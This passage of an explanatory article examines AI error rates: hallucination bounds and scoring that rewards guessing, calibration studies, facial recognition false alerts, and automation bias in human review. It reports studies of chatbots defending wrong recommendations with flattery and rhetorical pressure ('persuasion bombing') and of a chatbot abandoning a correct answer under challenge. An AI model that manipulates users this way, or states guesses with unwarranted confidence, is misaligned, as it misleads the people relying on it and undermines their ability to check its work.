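V is the number of valid statements. V/E is small when there are many ways to be wrong, as with birthdays, where each person has one right date and 364 wrong ones. The last term, δ (delta), measures one kind of miscalibration, the gap between how often the model gives its own text a probability above 1/E and how often it gives real text one. Training normally keeps this gap small, because a model with a large gap could fit the training text better just by scaling some of its probabilities up or down.

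The proof covers the two mistakes the model can make on the test. One is to mark a false statement as true. Each false statement makes up 1/(2E) of the test, but the model gives this one a probability above 1/E, so it writes the statement more than twice as often as it appears in the test. The other is to mark true statements as false because the model gives them low probabilities. If δ is small, low-probability statements are about as common in the model's output as in real text. True statements are too few to account for much of this low-probability output, so most of it must be false.

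Base models rarely misspell words because spelling follows patterns they can learn. For facts without such patterns, such as birthdays, Kalai and colleagues derive a minimum error rate from the "singleton rate", the share of training examples whose fact appears exactly once. For example, if the training data states birthdays 100 million times, and 20 million of those statements are the only mention of a particular person's birthday, the singleton rate is 20%. A base model should then get at least about 20% of birthday questions wrong.

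The errors may also be about people other than those 20 million. By a method that Alan Turing devised, the singleton rate estimates how often a question will concern someone whose birthday never appeared in the data. If a fifth of the statements so far concern people mentioned only once, roughly a fifth of further statements will concern people not mentioned before. A base model that guesses those people's birthdays will be wrong 364 times out of 365.

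The exact bound is a little weaker than "at least 20%" because it subtracts (35 + 6 ln N)/√N for N training examples, along with δ and a small term for the number of wrong dates. If δ is zero, the guaranteed minimum is about 18% for 100 million examples and about 8% for one million. Actual error rates can be higher. Most books and articles get several mentions online, so their singleton rate should be low, but models have often invented references. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, the peer-reviewed version of the work, suggest that poor models could explain these errors.

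### Why models guess instead of abstaining

None of this proves that a finished chatbot must hallucinate. Companies train base models further before releasing them, and this can teach a model to say "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues point out that anyone could combine a calculator with a database of questions and answers to make a system that never hallucinates, as long as it declined everything else. But that system would be of little use for most of what people ask. A model that abstains to avoid false answers will also withhold some correct ones, unless it can identify exactly which of its answers are wrong.

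Kalai and colleagues blame the persistence of hallucinations partly on how developers score models. If a test gives one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", a random guess at someone's birthday earns 1/365 of a point on average, while abstaining earns nothing. Under this scoring, guessing is always the better strategy, however unlikely the guess is to be right. Nine of the ten influential tests they examined gave no credit for "I don't know", and the tenth gave only partial credit.

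OpenAI illustrates the effect with two of its models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. The o4-mini model answered almost every question and got 24% right and 75% wrong. GPT-5 thinking mini declined 52% of the questions and got 22% right and 26% wrong. A ranking by accuracy puts o4-mini first, though it made nearly three times as many errors.

The alternative is to deduct points for wrong answers and tell the model how many. With a penalty of t/(1 − t) points, answering raises the expected score only if the chance of being right is above t. For a threshold of 75%, the penalty is three points, so an answer with a 60% chance of being right would score 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 points on average.

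Kalai and colleagues tested a simple way to reduce errors on four leading models of late 2025. Each model answered every SimpleQA question twice, then compared its two answers and abstained if they disagreed. For Google's Gemini 3 Pro, wrong answers fell from about 28% of questions to 9%, but right answers also fell, from 71% to 61%. Accuracy fell for the other three models too, so a developer who cared only about accuracy would have rejected the method. When the instructions stated the penalty for a wrong answer, the method improved all four models' scores. Without the method, every model scored below zero at penalties of three and nine points, worse than if it had declined every question.

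This shows that accuracy scores penalise caution, but it does not show how much of the hallucination in released models they cause. Developers choose what to reward in training and could penalise errors however public rankings score them. OpenAI itself accepts that evaluations do not directly cause hallucinations.

### The most right answers and the fewest wrong ones

One test that does penalise errors comes from Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models. The test, described in *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), has 6,000 difficult questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software. Models answer from memory, without searching the web, and are told that abstaining is better than answering wrongly. The net score is the percentage of questions a model gets right minus the percentage it gets wrong.

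In the current results, from Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 gets the most questions right, at 68%. Its net score (the percentage right minus the percentage wrong) is 46, so it gets about 22% wrong. Its hallucination rate, which is how often it gives a wrong answer when it doesn't give the right one, is therefore about 70%. Google's Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest hallucination rate, at 4%. Its net score is no higher than Fable's, so it gets at most about 49% of the questions right and between 2% and 4% wrong.

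Gemini 4 Carbon has the highest net score, at 54. Together with its hallucination rate of 11%, that implies it got about 59% of answers right and 4.5% wrong. The ranking depends on the penalty for wrong answers. With no penalty, Fable would rank first. If each wrong answer lost three points instead of one, the same answers would give Carbon about 45 and Fable about 2, hardly better than declining every question.

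A low hallucination rate can also be misleading, because a model that declines every question has a rate of zero. Among the 36 models that Jackson and colleagues tested in 2025, such a model would have come fourth on net score. In an earlier edition of the ranking, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience*, a very small model called MiniCPM5-1B had the lowest hallucination rate (1%). OpenAI suggests that small models can do well on this measure because a model with no ability in Māori can decline a question in Māori, while one with some ability has to assess whether it has enough to answer.

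The meaning of an error rate depends on what the errors are divided by. In 2025 Claude 4.5 Haiku got 16% of the questions right and had a hallucination rate of 26%, meaning that it gave wrong answers to 26% of the questions it didn't get right. It was therefore wrong on about 22% of all questions, the same share as Fable on the newer set. Fable's hallucination rate is much higher because it gets more questions right, which leaves fewer to divide its errors by. Someone reading an answer needs to know what share of the model's answers are wrong. Leaving aside partly correct answers, that share is about 24% for Fable and 58% for Haiku.

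These questions are deliberately hard, so error rates in everyday use are probably lower. The best net score on this test has also risen quickly, from 4.8 in 2025 to 54 now, even though Artificial Analysis has removed questions that had become too easy.

### Nine wrong alerts in Western Australia

The choice of denominator makes an even bigger difference in facial recognition. From 22 June to 31 October 2026, police in Western Australia used cameras on or near marked vehicles to compare passers-by with a list of people of interest. The list held around 4,000 people, according to Biometric Update's *Western Australia's LFR trial draws criticism over privacy risks, limited consultation*. The cameras scanned 1,380,882 faces and produced 292 alerts, nine of them incorrect. The Western Australian Police Force gives the error rate as 0.00065%, which is the nine errors as a share of all faces scanned.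 As a share of alerts, the error rate is 3.1%, or about one in 32.

Earlier totals show the same gap. Eurasia Review's *A Face Match Is Not An Arrest Warrant*, an opinion article, cites eight incorrect alerts among more than 905,000 scans. That is 0.0009% of the faces scanned but 3.8% of the 209 alerts. In the first week, two of 33 alerts were wrong (6%). These counts are so small that chance could change the percentages considerably.

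The share of faces that trigger a false alert measures the risk to a passer-by who is not on the list. An officer looking at an alert needs to know the share of alerts that are false. If the officer took 0.00065% as the chance that the alert was wrong, they would underestimate that chance by a factor of more than 4,000. Even so, about 97% of the alerts were correct.

As with gun detection, the share of alerts that are wrong depends on the base rate as well as on the technology. If b is the base rate of listed people in the crowd, h the share of them who trigger an alert and f the share of everyone else who do, then

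share of alerts that are wrong = f(1 − b) / [f(1 − b) + hb]

In the trial, there was one correct alert for about every 4,900 faces and one wrong alert for every 153,000. If the police had scanned the same number of faces in crowds with a hundredth as many people on the list, they would have got about three correct alerts and still about nine wrong ones, so three quarters of them would have been wrong.

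The base rate probably varied within the trial. At the Perth Royal Show, the cameras scanned 223,749 faces and produced 15 alerts, about a third as many per face as in the trial overall. If wrong alerts were as common per face there as elsewhere, one or two of the 15, roughly 10%, would have been wrong.

These figures do not count false negatives, people on the list whom the cameras missed, so they cannot show what share of listed people the cameras caught. The force says it uses a "conservative" threshold to keep incorrect alerts low, which makes such misses more likely. Eurasia Review argues that police should report incorrect alerts as a share of both scans and alerts, along with the interventions that follow and any serious errors discovered later.

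### Whether a system only has to beat people

People make errors too, so it is reasonable to argue that a system doesn't have to be perfect, only to make fewer errors than they do. If a program makes half as many mistakes as the staff who now do the work, rejecting it because it sometimes fails would harm more people than using it.

The comparison has to use the cases the system will actually handle, and it has to report results separately for different kinds of case. A system can beat the average person overall and still fail at things almost everybody gets right, as ChatGPT did in Dreyfuss and Raux's maths experiment. A fair comparison also counts false positives and false negatives separately, weighs the harm each does, and includes the cases the system declines. If those cases are left out, a program that leaves the hardest tenth to staff will look better than staff who have to decide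 them all.

The number of mistakes also depends on who makes the final decision. Suppose that, in 1,000 cases, staff alone would make 100 mistakes and a program alone would make 50. If staff accept everything the program produces, 50 mistakes remain. If they check its output, catch half of its mistakes and wrongly overrule 10 correct results, the total is 35. If they wrongly overrule 30, the total is 55, which is worse than not checking. The program's lower error rate is therefore a reason to use it, but whether staff should check its output depends on how well they check.

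A count of mistakes also can't always show how they are distributed. Ten clerks who misunderstand a rule will probably do so in different ways, and a colleague may notice. If every office uses the same program, a fault in it can affect similar cases everywhere, and a second opinion from another office will be wrong in the same way.

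## How a system's way of answering conveys certainty

Nobody can check everything a chatbot writes, so people have to decide which answers to check. Often they have only the answer itself to go on, including its wording, its length and how quickly it appeared. How well they choose depends on how often the system is right, how much confidence it states, and how sure people are of an answer after reading it.

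In a hypothetical example, a chatbot answers 75% of tax questions correctly and reports 85% confidence when asked, but its users are 95% sure its answers are right. The users overtrust it by 20 percentage points. The chatbot's stated confidence is 10 points higher than its accuracy, and the users' confidence is another 10 points higher than that.

### How well stated confidence matches accuracy

A model is well calibrated if 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are right, 60% of those it gives with 60% confidence are right, and so on. The table shows a hypothetical model that answers 200 questions.

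| Stated confidence | Answers | Right answers | Share right | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 50 | 40 | 80% | 20 points too low |
| 80% | 50 | 40 | 80% | None |
| 100% | 100 | 90 | 90% | 10 points too high |

The model's stated confidence averages 85%, and it gets 85% of the questions right, which suggests perfect calibration. But its confidence is too low for some answers and too high for others, including ten wrong answers that it presented as certain. Researchers therefore also calculate the expected calibration error, which averages the gap between confidence and accuracy across groups of answers, ignoring the gap's direction and giving larger groups more weight. Here it is 0.25 × 20 + 0.25 × 0 + 0.5 × 10, or 10 percentage points.

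Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, tested 11 models from 2024 and 2025 on six sets of questions, asking each for the probability that its answer was correct. On average, the models' stated confidence was 88% and their accuracy was 79%. They were overconfident when solving logic puzzles from a law school entrance test and recognising false answers. All but the smallest model were underconfident on easier science trivia and reading comprehension.

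To vary the difficulty without changing the task, the researchers gave the models a person's sex and minimum age and asked them to guess the age at which the person would die. The models also had to state the chance that their guess was within one, five, ten or 20 years of the correct age. The researchers could calculate the true chance from US life tables. For the one-year margin, the average stated confidence was 34.2% and the true chance was 9.6%. For the 20-year margin, the figures were 80.5% and 92.0%. The true chance rose by 82 points from the one-year margin to the 20-year margin, but stated confidence rose by only 46.

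People show the same pattern, and part of the explanation may be statistical. Confidence that only loosely follows the chance of being right will tend to be too high on hard questions and too low on easy ones. The nine-point gap between confidence and accuracy therefore depends partly on which questions the researchers chose, and easier questions could have shrunk or reversed it.

Five of the models were "reasoning" models, which developers train to work through a problem before answering. On the life expectancy questions, these were well calibrated, averaging 53.5% confidence and a score of 54.2%. The other six averaged 66.5% confidence and a score of 52.8%. This suggests that overconfidence isn't inevitable, though it has been persistent. CMU's *AI Chatbots Remain Overconfident* describes a study that found overconfidence in successive versions of ChatGPT, Gemini and two Claude models over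 two years.

*Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (Barkan, Black and Sourbut, 2025) tested how well models predict their own success at programming, and found that reasoning did not help. In the first experiment, the models estimated their chances before attempting each of 1,140 short tasks, and every model overestimated its success rate. More capable Claude models were less overconfident than weaker ones, but the GPT and Llama models showed no such trend.

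In the second experiment, each model could accept or decline nine jobs, earning a dollar for each success and losing one for each failure. The researchers chose the jobs so that the model could do about half of them. All the models still predicted a success rate above 50% after seeing the results of their earlier jobs. Their decisions were roughly rational given those predictions, so the poor results came mainly from predictions that were too high. On longer software repairs, every Claude Sonnet model became more overconfident as the work went on, so a system's estimate near the end of a job is not always more reliable than its estimate at the start.

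### Why training may reward assured answers

Tests that give no credit for "I don't know" encourage models to guess, but this doesn't fully explain why the guesses sound so certain. Another possible cause is the training that turns a base model into a chatbot that follows instructions.

Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, compared six models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families before and after this training. They measured confidence as the probability each model gave each option in multiple-choice questions. The training and the chat format together raised average accuracy from about 68% to 73%, but also raised the expected calibration error from about 6 points to 22. The training accounted for most of that increase and the chat format for about 3 points. The increase varied widely between models, with the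 error rising from 6 to 11 points for the larger Llama model and from 6 to 42 for the smaller Gemma model.

The researchers also showed a model the same answer either as its own earlier reply or as something the user had written, and asked how likely the answer was to be right. Average confidence was 16 to 27 points higher when the answer was presented as the model's own, depending on how they asked. They tested every option for each question, including the wrong ones, so better answers cannot explain the extra confidence.

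Human preferences may contribute to chatbots sounding too certain. Developers often have people compare pairs of answers, then train a separate reward model to predict which answer people will prefer. The chatbot learns to write answers that the reward model scores highly. Suppose two answers give the same date, but one adds that it might be wrong. A rater who doesn't know the date may prefer the answer without the caveat because it sounds more knowledgeable. If enough raters do this, the chatbot learns to leave out caveats even when they would be useful.

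Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues cite research by Leng and others which found that reward models often give higher scores to confident answers, whether or not they are correct. *Too Sure for Our Own Good* (Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues, 2026) reports a user study in which people considered an AI system more useful when it expressed high confidence, and also when its confidence was well calibrated.

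The before-and-after comparison is evidence that the extra training harms calibration, but it cannot show that people's preference for confident answers is the reason. The training usually also includes learning from written examples, and the researchers did not test that effect separately from the effect of human preferences. The six models were also fairly small ones with public base versions, and the effect could be larger or smaller in the leading commercial chatbots.

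### What readers take for certainty

Most users never ask how confident a model is as a percentage, so they have to judge an answer from its text. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, tested how well people do this with 301 US adults and three models: GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and a small version of GPT-4o. In the first experiment, participants read a question and the model's explanation of its answer, then estimated the chance the answer was right. The researchers compared these estimates with the probabilities the models assigned to their answers, which users do not normally see.

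Participants' confidence estimates were less accurate than the models' own probabilities, and on multiple-choice questions they were mostly too high. Participants were also bad at telling right answers from wrong ones. Given one right and one wrong answer picked at random, the models' probabilities were higher for the right one 75% to 78% of the time, but participants' estimates were higher for it only 59% to 60% of the time. Guessing would give 50%. The models' probabilities therefore contained useful information about which answers were doubtful, but the explanations conveyed little of it to participants.

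The researchers deliberately included many questions on which the models had low confidence, so the models answered only 50% to 63% correctly. People would probably overestimate a chatbot's accuracy by less in everyday use, where more of its answers are correct.

A second experiment varied the length of the explanations and how sure they sounded. For GPT-3.5, the long explanations had a median of 115 words and the short ones 34, while a third kind gave only the answer and a phrase such as "I am somewhat sure". Participants were more confident after a long explanation than a short one, and least confident when there was no explanation. But longer explanations did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones. They did so 54% of the time with long explanations and 57% with none, a difference that could be due to chance. A language model can write a long explanation just as easily for a wrong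 answer, even though the length may suggest that someone has thought the problem through.

Participants were much less confident after "I am not sure" than after "I am somewhat sure", and most confident after "I am sure". In the cases where the phrase matched the model's own probability, participants' estimates were more accurate and they were better at spotting wrong answers. Their own answers did not improve, probably because most did not know enough to replace a doubtful answer with a better one. When participants chose a different answer from the model's, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of the same questions. Accepting the model's answer was often the better option for these participants, even when they had good reason to doubt it.

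*Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) measured how often people relied on an answer depending on the phrase that introduced it. They relied on it 4% of the time after "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 52% after "I'm pretty sure it's" and 96% after "I am certain it's". After the neutral phrase "I would answer it's", they relied on it 68% of the time, the same as after "I'm fairly sure it's". An answer phrased without any expression of certainty can therefore be as persuasive as one phrased with moderate certainty. The percentages are all multiples of four, which suggests only about 25 judgements per phrase, so the smaller differences may not mean much.

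People also infer confidence from how a system behaves. In seven experiments reported in *Beliefs about accuracy shape confidence attributions to humans and artificial agents* (Colombatto and Fleming, 2026), participants watched a person or a machine make choices, such as which of two grainy images contained a faint striped pattern, and rated how confident it seemed from 0 to 100. They gave higher ratings to faster choices and, among correct choices, to those on easier images. Speed is a reasonable cue for people, who tend to hesitate when they are unsure. But a chatbot's speed also depends on its computing power and the length of its answer, so a quick reply to a hard question is weak evidence that the reply is right.

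Participants also judged the machine more confident than a person who behaved the same way. In the first experiment, a robot and a person had matching accuracy and response times, but participants rated the robot's confidence at 54 and the person's at 46. The gap was about as large in an experiment that used no pictures and described the machine as a "computer algorithm", so it did not depend on a human-like appearance. The gap was four points on a quiz about countries' populations, and there was no overall gap when the task was recognising emotions in faces.

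Prior beliefs about accuracy help to explain this. In the final experiment, participants first watched two artificial agents, one more accurate than the other. The agents then performed equally well, but participants still rated the previously more accurate agent's confidence at 59 and the other's at 55. An agent's early success can therefore make its later answers seem more certain than its behaviour alone would suggest.

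The agents that seemed more confident were also believed more. In another of the experiments, participants could change their choice after receiving advice, and they did so more often when the advice came from an algorithm than from a person. None of these agents was a chatbot. In several of the experiments, the gap also narrowed as participants watched more choices, so the effect could be weaker among people who use a system every day.

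A system's apparent confidence can also affect how sure people are of their own judgement. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (Koch, 2026), a review of research on AI and self-assessment, describes a randomised experiment by Li and colleagues in which participants became more or less sure of their own judgements in line with the confidence that an AI system expressed. Those who had worked with a highly confident system remained more sure of themselves when they no longer had its help. Immediate feedback reduced this effect but did not remove it.

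### When users challenge an answer

*GenAI as a Power Persuader*, a study by researchers including Steven Randazzo and Kate Kellogg, examined what happened when consultants at Boston Consulting Group doubted GPT-4's answers and asked it to justify them. The consultants had to recommend which of a fictitious company's clothing brands deserved investment. According to Walsh's *How generative AI ‘persuasion bombs’ users*, the researchers logged 4,339 prompts from 72 consultants and classified the persuasive tactics in the replies.

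When a consultant first questioned a recommendation, GPT-4 typically defended it with more statistics. If the consultant persisted, GPT-4 added apologies, flattery and promises of transparency but kept the same recommendation. After further challenges, it used a wider mix of arguments, claims to credibility and attempts at rapport. In one reply, it apologised "for the confusion" and then suggested that the consultant had not provided any financial data. The researchers call this "persuasion bombing" and report that it happened even when the recommendation was wrong.

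The study has been influential in the press, but there are reasons for caution. Downes points out that the model dates from 2023 and doubts that the business case had a correct answer. If it didn't, the model was not necessarily wrong to keep to its recommendation. Asking a model to justify an answer also invites it to defend that answer. The number of consultants differs between accounts. *LLMs Are Manipulating Users with Rhetorical Tricks* (Stackpole, 2026) gives 244, perhaps because it includes people who never challenged the model. Walsh describes what GPT-4 wrote but not how many consultants changed their minds because of it.

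Chatbots can also give in too easily. In *Honest Non-Signals*, Mishra (2026) showed Claude an altered version of a well-known optical illusion in which two equal circles look different in size. In his version, one circle really was larger, and Claude correctly identified it. When he asked whether it was sure and suggested this was the usual illusion, Claude apologised and said the circles were the same size. Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever* describes a familiar outcome in which a chatbot admits a mistake and then makes a new one.

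Mishra's example is a single conversation, and models probably differ in how they respond to pressure. Still, a chatbot can defend a wrong answer or abandon a right one, so its reaction to a challenge is a poor test of whether the original answer was right. Clear Spark Digital's survey found that many people use this test anyway.

### Warnings that appear on every answer

Michael and colleagues note that ChatGPT displays the notice "ChatGPT can make mistakes. Check important info", and that other chatbots have similar ones. The notice is accurate, but it is the same for every answer, so it cannot help users decide which answers to check.

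Expressions of doubt in a model's answers could be more useful if they appeared when an answer is likely to be wrong. Seifried (2026), in *What if AI Knew When to Say "I Don't Know"?*, argues that models already write phrases such as "please verify" constantly, often for no good reason. The article is an opinion piece for the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, and doesn't count how often this happens. The subtitle of *Relying on the Unreliable*, by contrast, refers to models' "reluctance to express uncertainty". Both descriptions could be right, because a model can hedge on many correct answers and still state many wrong ones without qualification.

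Suppose a chatbot gives 100 answers, of which 80 are right, and expresses doubt about 30 of them. If it chooses the 30 at random, about 80% of the answers will be right with or without an expression of doubt, so the reader can't use the doubts to find errors. If it instead expresses doubt about 15 of the 20 wrong answers and 15 of the right ones, only half of the doubted answers are right, compared with 93% of the others. The reader now knows which answers most need checking, even though the chatbot expresses doubt just as often.

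People who keep seeing warnings on answers that turn out to be right have good reason to stop reading the warnings, as they might ignore an alarm that keeps going off for nothing. This is a plausible drawback of constant disclaimers, but it is inferred from how people treat other warnings, not from the chatbot experiments described here.

There is better evidence, from Fregosi and colleagues, that low stated confidence led users to reject even accurate suggestions. In the invented example, readers who rejected all 30 doubtful answers would avoid 15 wrong ones but lose 15 right ones. A percentage would let them distinguish slight doubt from serious doubt if the model was well calibrated. On the hardest life expectancy questions, models stated 34% confidence when the true chance was about 10%, so even a reader who took the number literally would have trusted the answer too much.

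## How trust weakens human checking

Many organisations that use AI for important decisions have a person review its output before anyone acts on it. In Monash Business School's *AI blind spot*, the economist Rigissa Megalokonomou calls this the standard reassurance: "don't worry, a human will check the AI's work". The check works only if the reviewer looks for errors, knows enough to recognise them and is willing to overrule the system. People who trust a system tend to check its output less closely, and after relying on it for years they may lose the knowledge to spot its errors.

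### Why reviewers look less closely

Suppose an official reviews a program's decisions on benefit claims, 2% of which are wrong. More than a third of all batches of 50 cases will contain no errors. After finding nothing for a while, the official has less reason to expect the next check to be worthwhile. They may start by reading every document in the file, then read only the program's summary, and eventually approve cases at a glance. By then they will be missing more errors, and because a missed error looks like a correct decision, the program will seem more reliable than before even though its error rate is the same.

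A careful reviewer can become too confident in an AI system after seeing a run of correct decisions. Someone who has thoroughly checked 100 decisions and found no errors can be 95% confident only that the error rate is below about 3%. At a 3% error rate, the next 10,000 decisions would include about 300 errors.

A reviewer can also miss evidence in several ways. If a payslip in the file contradicts the program's figure, the reviewer might never open it, might open it and decide it must be out of date, or might look at the number without noticing that it doesn't match.

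Disagreeing also usually takes more work than agreeing. The official may only have to click a button to accept the program's decision, but may have to work out the right answer, write an explanation and take the blame for any mistake if they reject it.

Linda Skitka, who helped to coin the term "automation bias", says in Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) that people may check a computer less because they treat it as a member of the team. People often make less effort when they share a job, just as they cheer less loudly in a group than alone. She says they may also see the computer as an authority cleverer than they are. Aviation Today adds that self-doubt could have the same effect. A pilot who has not been following events closely may assume that they have missed something, rather than that the computer is wrong.

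### Failures in a simulated cockpit

In 1999, Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick published the experiment behind much of this research, which tested whether people with an automated aid miss things they would notice without one. According to *Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, 80 students each completed eight simulated flights of just over eight minutes. They used a joystick to follow a moving target, watched a set of gauges, and pressed a button whenever their aircraft passed a marked point on a map. Half also had a computer aid that announced events and told them which button to press.

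The researchers warned these students that the aid could be wrong, but told them that the gauges and the map were always right. The aid failed to announce six of the 100 events and gave a wrong instruction on another six. The table shows the average number of correct responses.

| What the aid did | Events | Correct with the aid | Correct without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gave the right instruction | 88 | 83.0 | 71.9 |
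| Gave no instruction | 6 | 3.6 | 5.8 |
| Gave a wrong instruction | 6 | 2.1 | 6.0 |
| All events | 100 | 88.7 | 83.7 |

Students with the aid missed 41% of the events it failed to announce, while students without it missed 3% of the same events. Students with the aid also followed 65% of its wrong instructions, although the correct information was on the same screen. Only one student followed none of the wrong instructions, and 23% followed all six.

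The scoring slightly favored the unaided students. For the unannounced events, pressing any button counted as noticing. The unaided students also received no wrong instructions, so the totals count all six events with wrong instructions as correct for them. They still did worse overall, because students with the aid gave about 11 more correct responses on ordinary events and only about six fewer when the aid failed. If the students had behaved the same way with a less reliable aid, the benefit would have disappeared once the aid failed on about one event in five.

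On average, the students estimated that the aid announced 81% of events, so they did not describe it as infallible. The true figure was 94%, and anyone relying on a questionnaire would have concluded that they undertrusted it. Their behaviour matched their answers about responsibility more closely. Those who agreed more strongly that the aid let them hand over responsibility for the gauges and the map made more errors of both kinds.

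Professional pilots showed a similar gap between what they said and what they did. According to Aviation Today, researchers reminded pilots before a simulated flight that five other indicators could confirm an engine fire. Nearly all of them still shut down an engine after a false fire message. In a questionnaire afterwards, the same pilots said that such a message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire.

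In a later experiment, Skitka found that 48 pairs of students made about as many errors of both kinds as 48 students working alone. The co-pilot in each pair also had multiplication problems to do, so could not give the instruments full attention, but many real second reviewers also have other work.

Laboratory experiments may exaggerate how readily people accept wrong advice. *Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming* found that people matching photographs of faces performed much worse when the AI's prediction was wrong. It notes that their mistakes had no consequences, which may have made them more willing to agree with the AI. Real reviewers have more reason to be careful, but they also work for much longer than the hour or so that an experiment lasts.

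### When disagreeing takes more work

Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, tested the effect of making it harder to disagree with an AI on 2,784 people in the United States. Each participant saw ten tables of greenhouse gas emissions from company reports, each with a figure that an AI had supposedly taken from it, and had to decide whether the figure was correct. The researchers had chosen the figures themselves, so they knew which were wrong. Half the participants only had to mark a wrong figure as wrong. The others also had to find the right one and type it in.

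Participants who had to supply a correction rejected fewer of the AI's figures, so they accepted more wrong figures but rejected fewer correct ones. Their accuracy was 68%, against 66% for the others, and a statistical model that allowed for participants' characteristics found no reliable difference. The extra work changed the type of mistakes people made more than the number. This matters if accepting a wrong figure does more harm than rejecting a correct one.

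The study also tested whether early experience with a system affects later checking. The first three figures were all correct for half the participants and all wrong for the other half, but this made no measurable difference to how many errors they caught in the remaining seven. Beck and colleagues cite earlier research in which people relied on a system more, and made more errors, if they saw its strengths before its weaknesses. By contrast, in the soldier-spotting experiment that Dzindolet and colleagues described, the detector's mistakes misled students even when it was only 60% accurate. The evidence that people catch fewer failures when they expect a system to be reliable is mixed. Three figures may also be too few to create a strong expectation, and neither experiment followed people through thousands of mostly correct outputs.

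Participants spent an average of 71 seconds on each of the first three tables and 48 seconds on each of the rest. Their attention may have faded, or they may have got better at the task. They spent about as long on wrong figures (54 seconds) as on correct ones (55 seconds), which suggests that the wrong figures did not usually make them stop and look again. A bonus of 75 pence for the most accurate tenth of participants had no clear effect, though a larger or more attainable reward might have.

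Attitudes to AI made more difference. A week before the task, 1,230 of the participants completed a survey about AI and automation. Those with more favourable views missed more errors and were less accurate, even after the researchers allowed for age, sex, ethnicity and time spent. Sceptical participants caught more errors but also rejected more correct figures.

The design probably made scepticism look better than it would be in ordinary use. Four of the seven scored figures were wrong, so a participant who rejected everything would have been right 57% of the time, compared with 2% of the time if only 2% of figures were wrong. Sceptics would probably still catch more errors in that case, but they might be less accurate overall because they would have many more correct figures to reject by mistake.

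### Harsh grades from an algorithm

The participants in that study were not experts, and all of them believed the figures came from an AI, so the study could not show whether the AI label itself affects experts. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) tested this in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?* by giving 1,339 schoolteachers in Greece the same error under different labels.

Each teacher saw one piece of student work with a grade of 5 out of 10 and a list showing which of the five answers were correct. For some teachers, four answers were correct and the fair grade was 8, so the grade of 5 was harsh. For others, only one answer was correct and the fair grade was 2, so the grade of 5 was lenient. The researchers randomly assigned teachers to be told that the grade came from either a colleague or an algorithm, then asked them what grade the work deserved.

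When the grade was harsh, teachers who thought an algorithm had produced it ended up further from the fair grade than those who thought a human had. The average distance was 1.59 points with the AI label and 1.39 with the human label. After the researchers adjusted for differences between teachers, the gap was 0.30 points, or 22% of the human-label average. When the grade was lenient, the label made no clear difference, but the estimate was too imprecise to rule out an effect of about half a point in either direction.

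The AI label influenced teachers less than the suggested grade did. The harsh grade was 3 points from the fair one, and even when teachers thought a colleague had assigned it, the grades they gave were on average almost halfway from the fair grade to the harsh one. People seem reluctant to overrule any grade already on the page, and the AI label added somewhat to that reluctance.

Goulas and colleagues suggest that teachers take an algorithm's strictness as a sign of competence. The study's statistical analysis fits this idea, but the teachers rated the algorithm's ability below a colleague's in both situations, even though they deferred more to the algorithm. They gave these ratings after choosing a grade, so the ratings may partly reflect a wish to justify that grade.

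The effect was clear among younger teachers, those with postgraduate degrees and those who felt confident with technology, but not among their counterparts. Monash Business School presents this as one of the study's most striking findings, but the estimates for some of the contrasting groups overlap, so it is not certain that confident users of technology are worse at this kind of checking. The study does show that expertise and a visible correct answer did not stop teachers from deferring. Each teacher graded only one exercise, so a long run of correct grades cannot have made them complacent.

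### Losing the skill to check

Even an attentive reviewer has to know enough to recognise an error. Beck and colleagues put different kinds of error into the AI's figures. Participants caught 82% of errors such as a mistyped digit, and about 77% of figures taken from the wrong year or category. They caught only 31% of the errors that they had to understand the rules on which emissions count to spot. Even people who distrust a system can miss an error of that kind, so not every missed error is a sign of overtrust.

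Lisanne Bainbridge warned that operators lose skills they no longer practise, and checking depends on those skills. An accountant who used to prepare tax returns can often sense that a figure is too low. After ten years of approving returns prepared by a program, the accountant may have lost that sense, and a trainee who has only ever approved such returns may never have acquired it. People must also handle the cases that the program can't, which often need the most skill.

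Some evidence on AI and learning fits this account. *The Psychology of Learning from Machines* (Qadir and Mumtaz, 2026) cites a study in which students who practised with generative AI did better during practice, but then scored 17% worse on an exam without it than students who had never used it. However, these students were still learning, so they may have failed to gain a skill rather than lost one, and the exam did not test whether they could find an AI's mistakes. Motivation could also matter. Beck and colleagues mention research in which people who had worked with AI were more bored and less motivated when they returned to working alone.

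If skills do fade, the damage may be hard to see while the system works well. The accountant's office would produce accurate returns for years and discover the problem only when the program began making a new kind of mistake.

### Counting the errors that get through

The harm that a system's errors cause depends on how often people use it, how often it is wrong, how many of its errors people catch and how bad the rest are:

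harm = uses × error rate × (1 − share of errors caught) × severity

The first three terms give the number of uncaught errors, those that pass the human check and that someone acts on. Suppose an agency makes 10,000 decisions with one of three systems, and its staff trust the two newer systems so much that they rarely look for errors.

| System | Error rate | Errors | Share caught | Uncaught errors |
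|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 4% | 400 | 75% | 100 |
| New | 2% | 200 | 20% | 160 |
| Newest | 1% | 100 | 20% | 80 |

Overtrust can cancel the benefit of a better system, but it does not always do so. The new system makes half as many errors as the old one but leaves 60% more errors uncaught. Staff would have to catch at least half of the new system's errors to match the old result. The newest system leaves fewer errors uncaught than the old one, even though staff still catch only a fifth of its errors. If they continued to catch 20%, any system with an error rate below 1.25% would leave fewer than 100 errors uncaught.

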